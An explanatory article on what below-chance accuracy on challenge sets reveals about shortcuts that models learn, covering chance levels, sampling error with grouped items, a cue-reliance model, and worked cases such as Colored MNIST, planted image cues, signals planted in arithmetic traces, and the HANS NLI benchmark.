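# What below-chance accuracy on adversarial test subsets reveals about learned shortcuts

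## What an accuracy below chance means

A machine-learning model's accuracy is the share of test items it answers correctly, and the chance level is the accuracy that guessing would produce. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have "yes" as the correct answer, coin tosses would get about 50 right. They would get 30 or fewer right only about four times in 100,000 attempts, so guessing is not a believable explanation for a model that gets 30 right. Something in the questions, or in the make-up of the test, leads the model to wrong answers.

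Researchers who study language models often take below-chance accuracy as proof that the model has learned a shortcut, and they often name the shortcut too. A shortcut is a learned rule that answers from a cue instead of doing the intended task. A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the correct answer in the training data without determining it. In natural language inference (NLI), for example, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). When the two sentences share most of their words, the premise often entails the hypothesis, so word overlap is a cue. But "The teacher said that the bus had left" contains every word of "The bus had left" and does not entail it.

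A cue can be in the training data without any model using it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with bird photographs. Pictures of waterbirds mostly have water in the background, so the background predicts the kind of bird, but a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on the background. Reliance is the degree to which a model's answers change because the cue is present. Identification is harder because it requires showing that one named cue causes the errors, rather than another feature that occurs with it. For example, photographs with water also tend to be bluer, so a model might be using the blue color instead of the water.

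Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy example to show that ordinary test data are little help in revealing which rule a network has learned. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three work equally well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between location and shape, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, which showed that the network had relied on location.

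The network fell only to chance because location in the new pictures no longer gave any information about the answer. To push it below chance, the researchers would have had to put the stars where the moons used to be. A shortcut produces a below-chance score only on a test where the cue points to the wrong answer. Researchers deliberately build such tests, called challenge sets, to target suspected shortcuts. The best-known is HANS, a collection of NLI sentence pairs designed to make reliance on word overlap fail. Test items are cue-aligned if the cue points to the correct answer and cue-opposed if it points to a wrong one. Researchers have also built challenge sets for reward models, which score responses to a prompt and which developers use to train a language model or select its outputs. RM-Bench, for example, makes reward models choose between a correct response and an incorrect one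 with a more appealing style.

### Chance level and sampling error

A test has no single chance level, because there is more than one way to guess. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, compare two trivial classifiers for two-answer tasks. One tosses a coin and gets half the items right on average, whatever the mix of labels. The other always gives the most common label, so its accuracy equals that label's share of the items. If 80% of the correct answers are "yes", the coin averages 50%, constant "yes" gets 80% and constant "no" gets 20%. A model that scores 45% on this test is below chance if chance means the coin toss or constant "yes", but far above chance if it means constant "no".

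Chance accuracy also depends on the number of answers and the scoring rule. With four equally common answers, guessing gets a quarter right. If a test gives credit only when a model gets both items of a pair right, flipping a coin for each item scores 25% on average. *Accuracy Measures for the Comparison of Classifiers* (2012) argues that lucky guesses depend on how the particular classifier guesses, so a proper correction for chance would need a separate model of guessing for each algorithm, which may be impossible to construct. A practical solution is to specify the kind of guessing used for comparison. "Below chance" then means below the score expected from that kind of guessing, by more than sampling error can explain.

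The usual check on sampling error is the binomial test. If a guesser gets each item right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of $k$ or fewer correct answers out of $n$ is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

If a coin answers 100 two-choice items, the probability of 40 or fewer correct answers is about 0.03, and the probability of 45 or fewer is about 0.18. A score of 40% is therefore hard to attribute to guessing, while 45% is unremarkable. Small tests give much weaker evidence. Three right out of ten is the same 30% as in the opening example, but a coin gets three or fewer right 17% of the time. Below-chance accuracy is also harder to detect when each item has more possible answers, because the chance level is closer to zero. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*,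 tabulate the case of four answers and 20 items, where a guesser expects five hits. The probabilities of zero, one and two hits are 0.003, 0.021 and 0.067, which add up to about 9%, so even an accuracy of 10% is compatible with guessing on such a test.

These are one-sided probabilities, which are appropriate if the researcher predicted a low score before seeing it. A researcher who would have been just as interested in a high score should double them, which raises the 0.03 to nearly 0.06. A low score is also more likely to appear by chance when a researcher checks many subsets. If someone divides a test into twenty subsets of 100 items and the model guesses throughout, the chance that at least one subset scores 40% or lower is about 44%.

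Steffens and colleagues use the lower end of the distribution in hearing tests to detect patients who fake hearing loss. A patient must have heard the right word to avoid it more often than chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) interprets below-chance scores on tests for feigned memory loss the same way, as purposeful avoidance of the correct answer. But Steffens and colleagues also list systematic errors by the listener, the examiner or the equipment as possible causes. So even for people, the statistics only exclude guessing, and identifying the cause takes other evidence.

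The binomial formula assumes independent guesses, and this assumption often fails on challenge sets. Many of these sets consist of sentence templates filled with different nouns and verbs, and a model that cannot handle a template tends to give the same answer to the near-identical sentences built from it. Suppose 100 items come from ten templates, all ten items of a template share one correct answer, and the model gives all ten the same answer. Then 40 items right out of 100 amounts to 4 templates right out of 10, and the probability of scoring that low or lower by guessing is 0.38 instead of 0.03.

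Real cases fall between full dependence and full independence. Survey statisticians account for partial dependence with the design effect, $1 + \rho(n-1)$, where $n is now the number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies it to model evaluation. With ten items per template and a correlation of one third, the design effect is 4, so the 100 items provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. The probability of getting ten or fewer right out of 25 by chance is 0.21.

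Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without an allowance for grouped questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the allowance made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which amounts to dividing the number of questions by about nine. On another reading test, RACE-H, the factor was only 1.10, so one has to measure the dependence rather than assume it. The correction is also unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50, and with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper against standard confidence intervals on small test sets, reports no ready-made non-Bayesian method for its small grouped data. A challenge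 set built from a dozen templates has too few groups for the correction to be reliable, however many sentences it contains.

Templates also make the score depend on the training run. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained the language model BERT ten times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of its HANS accuracy across runs was 1.51 points, compared with the 0.10 expected if answers to different items were independent. When they plotted which answers changed together, the blocks of correlated items matched the templates. This variation comes from retraining the model rather than from sampling different items, so it shows whether a below-chance score belongs to the training method or only to one trained model.

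### What reversing the answers shows

Suppose the score survives all this. Its meaning still depends on how the correct answers are spread over the items.

In the opening example the labels are balanced, with 50 items for each answer. A model that always says "yes" gets half of them right, and so, on average, does one that says "yes" at random 70% of the time. No preference for one label, however strong, can push the expected score below 50%. To score 30%, the model has to give answers that are anti-correlated with the correct ones. Reversing every answer would raise the accuracy to 70%, so the original answers carry as much information about the correct ones as those of a model that scores 70%.

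Chicco and Jurman's preferred measure expresses this as a correlation between answers and labels that runs from −1 to +1, with an expected value of 0 for random guessing. If the model gets 15 of the 50 "yes" items and 15 of the 50 "no" items right, the correlation is −0.4, and reversing every answer changes it to +0.4. The negative correlation may exist only because the test makers arranged for a cue to point to the wrong answer, in which case the information in the model's answers comes from the test's design. It therefore does not show that the model has the correct answers and withholds them.

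When every item in a subset has the same correct label, as in a collection of NLI pairs that are all non-entailments, 30% accuracy only means that the model predicted "entailment" on 70% of the items. It may predict "entailment" on 70% of *all* items, regardless of their content. Such a model would get 70% on an equally large subset of entailments and 50% on the two together, and its answers would have no relation to the correct labels. Reversing its answers would raise accuracy by 40 points on the non-entailments and lower it by 40 on the entailments.

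Correlation is undefined on a subset with only one label, because the correct answer does not vary and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman suggest substituting 0 when the model gives both answers and −1 when it gets every item wrong. These values are useful conventions for software, but a −1 is not evidence of anti-correlation, since a program that prints "entailment" without reading the input would receive −1 on the non-entailment subset and +1 on the entailment subset.

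Comparing results with those on other items can test whether a general preference for one label explains the errors. If the model labels 70% of the high-overlap non-entailments "entailment" but only 20% of the low-overlap ones, such a preference is not enough to explain them. Some difference between the two groups is responsible, though it need not be the overlap.

With three or more possible answers, reversal has no clear meaning. If a model gets 20% on a three-answer NLI test with balanced labels, where chance is 33%, replacing each of its answers with one of the other two at random would give 40%, only slightly better than guessing. The model's wrong answers are more useful evidence. If it relies on word overlap, most of its errors should be "entailment". If it instead divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels, or mostly answers "contradiction" when it is wrong, overlap is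 a poor explanation even though the accuracy is still 20%.

### How much reliance it takes

In a simple account of how reliance affects accuracy, a language model follows the cue on a share $r$ of the items and answers each of the rest correctly with probability $c$. On cue-aligned items, following the cue gives the correct answer, so accuracy is $r + (1-r)c$. On cue-opposed items, it gives a wrong answer, so accuracy is $(1-r)c$. The difference between the two accuracies is therefore $r$, whatever the value of $c$.

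| Share of items on which the model follows the cue ($r$) | Aligned, $c = 0.9$ | Opposed, $c = 0.9$ | Aligned, $c = 0.6$ | Opposed, $c = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 72% | 68% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 94% | 54% | 76% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 36% | 84% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 18% | 92% | 12% |

On a two-answer test, the cue-opposed accuracy falls below 50% when $r$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2c)$. For $c = 0.9$ that threshold is about 0.44, so a capable model can rely substantially on the cue, answering from it on four items in ten, and still score above chance on cue-opposed items. For $c = 0.6$ the threshold is only about 0.17, so if two models rely on the cue equally, the weaker one may score below chance while the stronger one does not. The gap between cue-aligned and cue-opposed accuracy is the better measure of reliance, but it requires a score on cue-aligned items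 as well.

Accuracy on ordinary items may not show how much a model relies on the cue. Suppose the cue points to the correct answer on 90% of ordinary items, and $c$ is also 0.9. Accuracy on these items is then $0.9r + 0.9(1-r)$, which is 90% for every value of $r$. Similarly, *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) notes that when a word tends to go with one label, a model can raise its overall accuracy by giving that label too often, so overall accuracy cannot measure the bias. The paper instead takes the items that contain a given feature and compares the error rate on those with the feature's usual label to the error rate on the rest.

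*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures a similar gap in image recognition. It sorts images by how strongly a cue is present and compares accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. Images at the low end lack the cue, whereas cue-opposed images contain a cue that points to the wrong answer. In the simple model, accuracy on cue-free items is $c$, and the gap between aligned and cue-free items is $r(1-c)$. With $r = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, that gap is only 6 points, while the gap between aligned and opposed items is 60 points. A small gap between aligned and cue-free items is therefore weak evidence that the model relies little on the cue.

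The weakest assumption in this analysis is that $c$ is the same on both kinds of item. If it is $c_a$ on aligned items and $c_o$ on opposed items, the gap becomes $r + (1-r)(c_a - c_o)$. A model that never uses the cue ($r = 0$) but scores 90% on the aligned items and 60% on harder opposed items would still show a gap of 30 points. This is a concern for challenge sets, because their cue-opposed sentences are often unusual in grammar or content.

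Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, faced the same problem when measuring reliance on seven cues in question answering, such as the distance between the answer and the nearest word from the question. They split the test items into two subsets by each cue and measured the difference in accuracy between them. To estimate how much of this gap came from natural difficulty, they also computed it for the dataset's human annotators. They consider a reduction in a model's gap meaningful only until it reaches the human gap. This is a sensible control, though people and language models may not find the same items hard. They also warn that a training method can shrink the gap just by lowering accuracy on the subset where the model does better, so they also report accuracy on the other subset.

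Two further simplifications in the model are that $r$ is equal on both kinds of item and that each answer comes from either the cue or the intended task. A neural network may well add up evidence from both. In that case, the cue changes only the close decisions, and $r$ depends on how many of them a test contains.

Psychologists have argued over nearly identical algebra for decades. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, reviews the process dissociation procedure, which Larry Jacoby introduced in 1991 to separate deliberate recollection from automatic familiarity. Jacoby compared a condition in which both processes favour the same response with one in which they conflict, and used the difference to estimate one process. The method also applies to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. Reading the word helps when word and ink match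 and misleads when they differ, so the word acts as the cue. In one experiment by Jacoby and Stephen Lindsay, the estimated influence of the word was 0.56 when most trials matched and 0.30 when most did not, while the estimate for colour naming barely changed (0.84 and 0.88). This suggests that the two quantities are separate, and such evidence is needed before trusting the estimates. Critics have disputed the assumption that the processes are independent, and Balota identifies a further strong assumption, that each process works identically in both conditions. The cue-following model needs a version of this second assumption.

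The interpretation also depends on which process acts first. In the model above, the cue acts first and the intended task decides the remaining items. *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, a study in which people identified guns and tools after seeing a face, uses equations with the opposite order, in which bias acts only when controlled processing fails. For the table row with 96% accuracy on aligned items and 36% on opposed items, the cue-first equations imply that the cue decides 60% of the items and the model is 90% accurate on the others. The task-first equations imply that the model manages the intended task on only 32% of the items and the cue supplies the answer on 94% of the rest. The two accuracies alone therefore can't distinguish a capable system that a cue overrides from a weak system that falls back on a cue.

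### From a low score to a named shortcut

To conclude from a below-chance score that a model learned a particular shortcut, a researcher has to establish five things.

1. The score is not noise. It lies below the level of a stated kind of guessing by more than sampling error, after allowance for shared templates and for the number of subsets that the researcher looked at.

2. The test did not produce the score by construction. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, describe how this can happen in brain imaging. The simplest case, which they credit to Ron Kohavi, needs no cue at all. Take a balanced dataset, hold out one item, and predict its label as the commonest label among the rest. Holding out the item has just put its own label in the minority, so the prediction is wrong every time and accuracy is 0%. Their own example has two conditions, A and B, and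 four runs. A comes first in two of the runs and second in the other two, and the measurement depends only on order: 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second. Hold out a run in which A came first. In the other three runs A came second twice, so the classifier learns that high values mean A, and it gets both held-out trials wrong. The same happens for each run in turn. The result is 0% accuracy with no difference between A and B.

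3. A cue explains the score. The errors fall on cue-opposed items, they go to the answer that the cue favours, and the model does better on items with the same correct label that lack the cue.

4. No rival cue explains it equally well. NLI pairs with high overlap and no entailment may also have longer premises, more embedded clauses or rarer verbs. To separate these, someone has to vary one while holding the others still, or make a counterfactual edit, which removes or adds the cue and leaves the correct answer as it was.

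5. The same cue operates on ordinary data. A model might fall back on word overlap only when a sentence is too strange for it to parse, and do the intended task on everything else. High accuracy on a second ordinary dataset does not settle this either way, because the second dataset may contain the same cue. Mikula and colleagues found that question-answering models trained on different datasets relied on the same cues to a comparable degree.

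## Coloured digits and other planted shortcuts

Researchers can check whether a low score reveals a shortcut by planting the shortcut in the training data. They then know what the cue is and how often it agrees with the correct answer, so they can calculate what a model that relied on the cue would score and compare that with a real model's score.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known dataset of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They made it from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, in three steps.

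1. The researchers gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flipped a random 25% of these labels. The result counts as the correct answer, even where it contradicts the digit.
3. They coloured the digit red if the correct answer was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour in some images. One training set has swaps in 20% of its images and the other in 10%. The test set has swaps in 90%.

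The label noise in step 2 makes colour a better predictor than shape in training, so a network has an incentive to use it. A digit's shape would predict its label perfectly without the noise, but with it, a rule that uses only shape scores 75% in all three sets. A rule that uses only colour scores 80% and 90% in the two training sets, an average of 85%, but only 10% in the test set.

| Rule or network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
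|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

A network trained in the ordinary way, to reduce its average error on the training images, scored 17.1% on the test, where guessing would give 50%. The standard deviation across ten runs was 0.6 points. Colour and shape imply different answers on 70% of the test images. If the network follows colour on a share $q$ of these conflicts and shape on the rest, its accuracy is $0.75 - 0.65q$, so a score of 17.1% means it followed colour on about 89% of them. The training accuracy is a little too high for this to be the full explanation, since no rule based only on colour and digit class has an expected accuracy above 85%. The network probably also memorised some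 of the randomly flipped labels.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to prevent this. IRM looks for features that support the same best classifier in every training set. Colour fails that requirement because it is more reliable in one training set than in the other, whereas shape is equally reliable in both. IRM raised the test accuracy to 66.9%, not far below that of the network given only greyscale images.

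That improvement may depend on how one chooses the method's settings, such as the strength of its penalty. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original settings came from a random search over 50 trials. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method of this kind is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. One common rule is to pick the settings that do best on held-out images from the training sets, which assumes that the test images are similar to those images. On Colored MNIST this rule favours colour, because a network that follows colour gets 85% on the held-out images and one that follows shape gets 75%.

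Even a score of exactly 10% would not show that a network ignores shape. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to yes-or-no inputs for shape and colour, and calculates what ordinary training converges to. The model outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the sign gives its answer. When both inputs point to "yes", the output is 0.89. When colour points to "yes" and shape to "no", it is 0.31. The sign always follows colour, so the model is wrong 90% of the time after the reversal, but its confidence also depends on shape.

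A model can also use colour without losing accuracy when colour reverses, because accuracy reveals a cue only if the cue changes the final answer. In a second case from the same paper, shape is right 90% of the time, and colour is right 80% of the time in one training set and 75% in the other. The sign of the model's output always follows shape, so accuracy stays at 90% after the reversal. But the loss, which is half the average squared error, rises from about 0.15 in training to 0.28, because colour still affects the model's confidence.

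### Reversing, randomising and removing a cue

If Arjovsky and colleagues had coloured the test digits at random instead of reversing the colours, colour would have agreed with the correct answer half the time, and the colour-only rule would have scored 50%. The network that followed colour in 89% of conflicts would have scored about 53%, which is hard to distinguish from the score of a network that had learned nothing.

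If colour agrees with the correct answer on a share $a$ of the test images, the expected accuracy is $0.75(1-q) + aq$. Randomising the colours sets $a$ to 0.5, so a stronger reliance on colour moves accuracy closer to 50% but never below it. Reversing the cue can push accuracy below 50% because colour then indicates the wrong answer more often than the right one. With $a = 0.1$, this happens once $q$ exceeds about 0.38.

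Removing a cue has less predictable effects. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023), in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, trained a network to name the digits in another coloured version of MNIST. It scored 99.90% on coloured test images and 38.41% on ordinary ones. Guessing among ten digits gives 10%, so the network had evidently learned something about shape.

They also gave each of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, its own artificial texture. A network trained on these images scored 88.0% with the textures and 0.50% without them, which is exactly chance for 200 classes. The accuracy of a network trained on the ordinary photographs also fell, from 41.43% to 2.21%, when it was tested on the textured ones. The unfamiliar look of the test images may therefore explain much of both drops, so the first network had not necessarily learned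 only textures.

### Congruent and incongruent photographs

For their main experiment, Dagaev and colleagues trained networks to tell apart the two classes in each of the 45 possible pairs from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each pair had 9,000 training images, and 30% of them contained a planted cue. The local version of the cue was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The global version was a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each class.

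The researchers then tested the networks on three versions of the test photographs. Congruent images carried the cue of their own class, incongruent images carried the cue of the other class, and neutral images carried no cue. After ordinary training, accuracy was very high on congruent images and low on incongruent ones. This held for both cues and both network designs, ResNet-56 and VGG-11, with ten training runs for each combination of cue and network.

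The low incongruent accuracy is easier to interpret than a low score on a typical challenge set. All three versions use the same underlying photographs, so natural difficulty cannot explain the gap between congruent and incongruent accuracy. The networks had trained mostly on images without a cue and classified the neutral images well, which shows that they could do the intended task but the cue overrode it on incongruent images.

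Dagaev and colleagues also tested the diagnosis by changing the training. They first trained a very small network, with one convolutional layer, that could learn the planted cue but not much about the objects. They then weighted each of the large network's training images by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the small network assigned to the correct class, so images with a high $p$ counted for little. Trained this way, the large network was about equally accurate on congruent, neutral and incongruent images.

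This supports the view that the cue caused the low scores, provided the weights singled out the images with the cue. Predicting from an image's weight alone whether it contained the cue was 91.5% accurate for the local cue and 90.4% for the global one. When the weights came from a large network instead, accuracy was 70.0% and 70.1%, no better than labelling every image cue-free, since 70% of them were. Training with the large network's weights also left accuracy on incongruent images well below accuracy on the others.

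### Where the wrong answers go

When a task has only two possible answers, every wrong answer on a cue-opposed item is the one the cue favours. With more possible answers, researchers can check whether the errors match the cue. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* with small language models that evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. The arithmetic keeps only the last digit of each result, so the numerical answers run from 0 to 9.

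Yang and colleagues compared a chain-of-thought model with a recursive model. The chain-of-thought model writes all its intermediate steps in one trace and can read the whole trace at every step. The recursive model solves each sub-problem in a separate context and passes back only the result. The researchers planted signals that were visible in the full trace but hidden from the recursive model. In training, the signals always agreed with the correct answer, but this no longer held in the test.

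In one of the six constructions, for example, the task is to add a number to the value of a long sub-expression, and the signal is the last digit of the sum of the first three intermediate results. Suppose these results are 4, 9 and 5, so the signal is 8, and the whole sub-expression equals 3. In training, the researchers would set the added number to 5, so the correct answer is also 8. In the test, they draw a new number, and if it is 1, the correct answer is 4 but the signal is still 8.

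The table gives the test results for 300 expressions per construction. The match rate is the share of the chain-of-thought model's answers that equal the planted signal.

| Planted signal | Recursive accuracy | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned deep in the computation | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| A hidden intermediate number | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Sum of the first three intermediate results | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
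| Sum of the last three intermediate results | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Sum of the positions of results equal to 0 | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Odd or even position of the final answer | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

In the third row, the chain-of-thought model scored 10.3%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. But 88.0% of its answers matched the planted signal, while guesses would match it only about 10% of the time. So a match rate can reveal a shortcut even when accuracy is not below chance.

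The match rate is stronger evidence than accuracy because the shortcut predicts which of the nine possible wrong digits the model will give. If the errors had another cause, such as general trouble with unfamiliar expressions, there would be no particular reason for them to match that digit. In the same paper, only accuracy is available for traces more than five times as long as the training limit, where the chain-of-thought model scored 9.7%. Yang and colleagues note that such errors do not identify what the model learned, which is why they planted the signals.

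Accuracy also depends on how often the signal matches the correct answer in the test. If the new answers were uniformly random, the two would match about one time in ten, and a model that always gave the signal as its answer would score about 10%. In the second row, the reported figures imply that they matched on at most 1% of the expressions, so nearly the same behaviour produced a score close to zero.

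In the last row, the match rate equals 100% minus the accuracy and adds no information, because every answer is "true" or "false" and the researchers kept only test expressions on which the signal was wrong. In the fourth and fifth rows, at least 19% and 15% of the answers, respectively, were neither correct nor equal to the signal, so the planted rule does not account for every error.

### When other cues change too

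All these diagnoses are convincing because the researchers knew which cue they had changed and kept rival cues from changing with it. In Colored MNIST, the digit shapes and the amount of label noise are the same in training and test. If the red digits had also been drawn with thicker strokes, and the test had reversed both features together, a network that relied on stroke thickness would have scored the same as one that relied on colour. The match rate would not have distinguished them either, because both cues would have predicted the same answer on every image.

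Natural images can also contain shortcuts that nobody planted. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that many image models associate watermarks with the class "carton" in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Adding a transparent watermark to the test images lowered the accuracy of one network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. A researcher who did not know about this cue would have had no reason to hold it constant while testing another cue. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) similarly say in *ShortcutProbe* that without labels for the suspected features, it is hard to identify which of them a model uses, even when its performance clearly drops.

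Match rates for natural cues can also change with the rest of the image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) found that image networks favour texture over shape when the two point to different classes. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) repeated the test with the background masked, which removed the texture outside the object and made the object's outline clearer. The networks then followed shape 66% of the time and texture 34%.

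## HANS: sentence pairs built against word overlap

The link between word overlap and entailment in NLI data is unintended, probably a by-product of how crowd workers write sentence pairs. Researchers had to guess that models would exploit it and then build a test for that guess. R. Thomas McCoy and Tal Linzen began with a pilot study, *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018). It used verbs such as "heard" and "believed", which can take either a noun or a whole clause. For example, "The Knights believed the story was awful" begins with "The Knights believed the story" but does not entail it.

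The two researchers generated 200 pairs of this kind and kept the 88 that most annotators found sensible and judged to be non-entailments. They tested five neural networks trained on MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs. The networks got between 3% and 24% right. Most of the correct answers were on pairs with a negation word in the premise only, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance" followed by "They heard the tapes". When the researchers removed the negation words, which didn't change the correct label, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%. Most of the correct answers had apparently come from a second shortcut, associating negation with contradiction, since the two often occur together in NLI training data. A model can therefore score somewhat above zero on a challenge set without having any of the intended skill.

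### Three heuristics and thirty templates

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) expanded the pilot into HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). HANS targets three heuristics, simple rules that often give the right answer, and all three predict "entailment". The last two columns of the table count the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each heuristic.

| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Example where it fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
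|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

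The rules are nested because a complete clause is also an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run consists of words from the premise. The counts in the first row therefore include those in the second, which include those in the third. Pairs with full overlap make up only 0.6% of MNLI, but 89% of them are entailments. A model may not learn much from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could handle them with the negation shortcut from the pilot and keep the overlap rule.

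For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. The vocabulary is small and interchangeable (doctors, lawyers, actors, senators), so that a model cannot identify a false hypothesis by its implausibility, as it could with "The book read the student". For templates that depend on a particular use of a verb, they chose only verbs that appear in that use at least 50 times in MNLI. They also ensured that no lexical-overlap item is a subsequence item and no subsequence item is a constituent item.

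### Near-perfect on one label, near zero on the other

They tested four models trained on MNLI. DA (Decomposable Attention) compares the words of the two sentences, ignoring word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines phrases according to a parse tree. BERT, then the state of the art, is a Transformer pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text. The last column of the table is the average over the six parts of HANS.

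| Model | MNLI | Entailment items | Non-entailment, lexical overlap | Non-entailment, subsequence | Non-entailment, constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 55% |

McCoy and colleagues give chance accuracy as 50%, which is correct for HANS as a whole but not for its entailment and non-entailment halves separately. The models choose among three labels, while HANS has only two, because the line between "contradiction" and "neutral" was often unclear for its sentences. The researchers took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "non-entailment". A model that picked one of the three labels at random would therefore get about 67% of the non-entailment items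 and 33% of the entailment items right.

Scores of 1% or 16% are below chance whether chance is 50% or 67%. But a score of 55% on the non-entailment items would be above one level and below the other, and some later models score close to that. Merging the labels did not cause the low scores. When McCoy and colleagues merged them before training instead of afterwards, BERT scored 4%, 2% and 20% on the three non-entailment parts. Adding up the probabilities of the two merged labels also made little difference, because the models almost always gave a single label more than half of the probability.

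None of the four models is below chance on HANS as a whole. BERT answered "entailment" on about 97% of the entailed pairs and 88% of the non-entailed pairs, so the correlation between its answers and the correct ones is about +0.18. For ESIM, the correlation is about +0.02. Reversing all of BERT's answers would lower its accuracy from 55% to 45%. The near-zero accuracies appear only on subsets with a single correct label, so they show that the models gave nearly all of these pairs the same label, not that they distinguished the two classes and reversed the labels.

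### Evidence that overlap was the cue

The three heuristics predict "entailment" for every pair, but confusing or wrongly labelled sentences might also produce low scores. To check this, McCoy and colleagues tested people on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and three linguists new to the dataset averaged 97%. The crowd figure comes from 95 participants, after the researchers excluded another 105 for missing at least one of ten easy control items. The sentences are harder for crowd workers than ordinary MNLI pairs, on which an earlier study found 92% accuracy. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so whatever makes the sentences hard for people does not explain why the models' errors lean towards "entailment".

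The researchers also retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, so their earlier low scores were evidently not due to an inability to process such sentences. The retraining is weaker evidence about which cue the models had used, because the 15,000 non-entailments among the new pairs would also fix a model that simply answered "entailment" to anything in the style of HANS.

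A test on sentences from outside HANS is more informative. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues had earlier built pairs of comparative sentences in which the hypothesis rearranges the words of the premise, for example by swapping the animals in a claim that a cat is nastier than a dog. These pairs share neither vocabulary nor templates with HANS. After the repair, BERT's accuracy on the short non-entailments rose from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on the short entailments stayed at 100%. If BERT had merely become more inclined to answer "non-entailment", it would have got some of the entailments wrong. It had become better at telling valid rearrangements from invalid ones, at least in short sentences. On long non-entailments, its accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%.

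### Uneven scores within the same overlap

If BERT had relied on word overlap alone, it would have scored 0% on every non-entailment template. It did score 0% on plain swaps of subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". But it scored 39% on conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists", even though the first sentence contains every word of the second in both cases.

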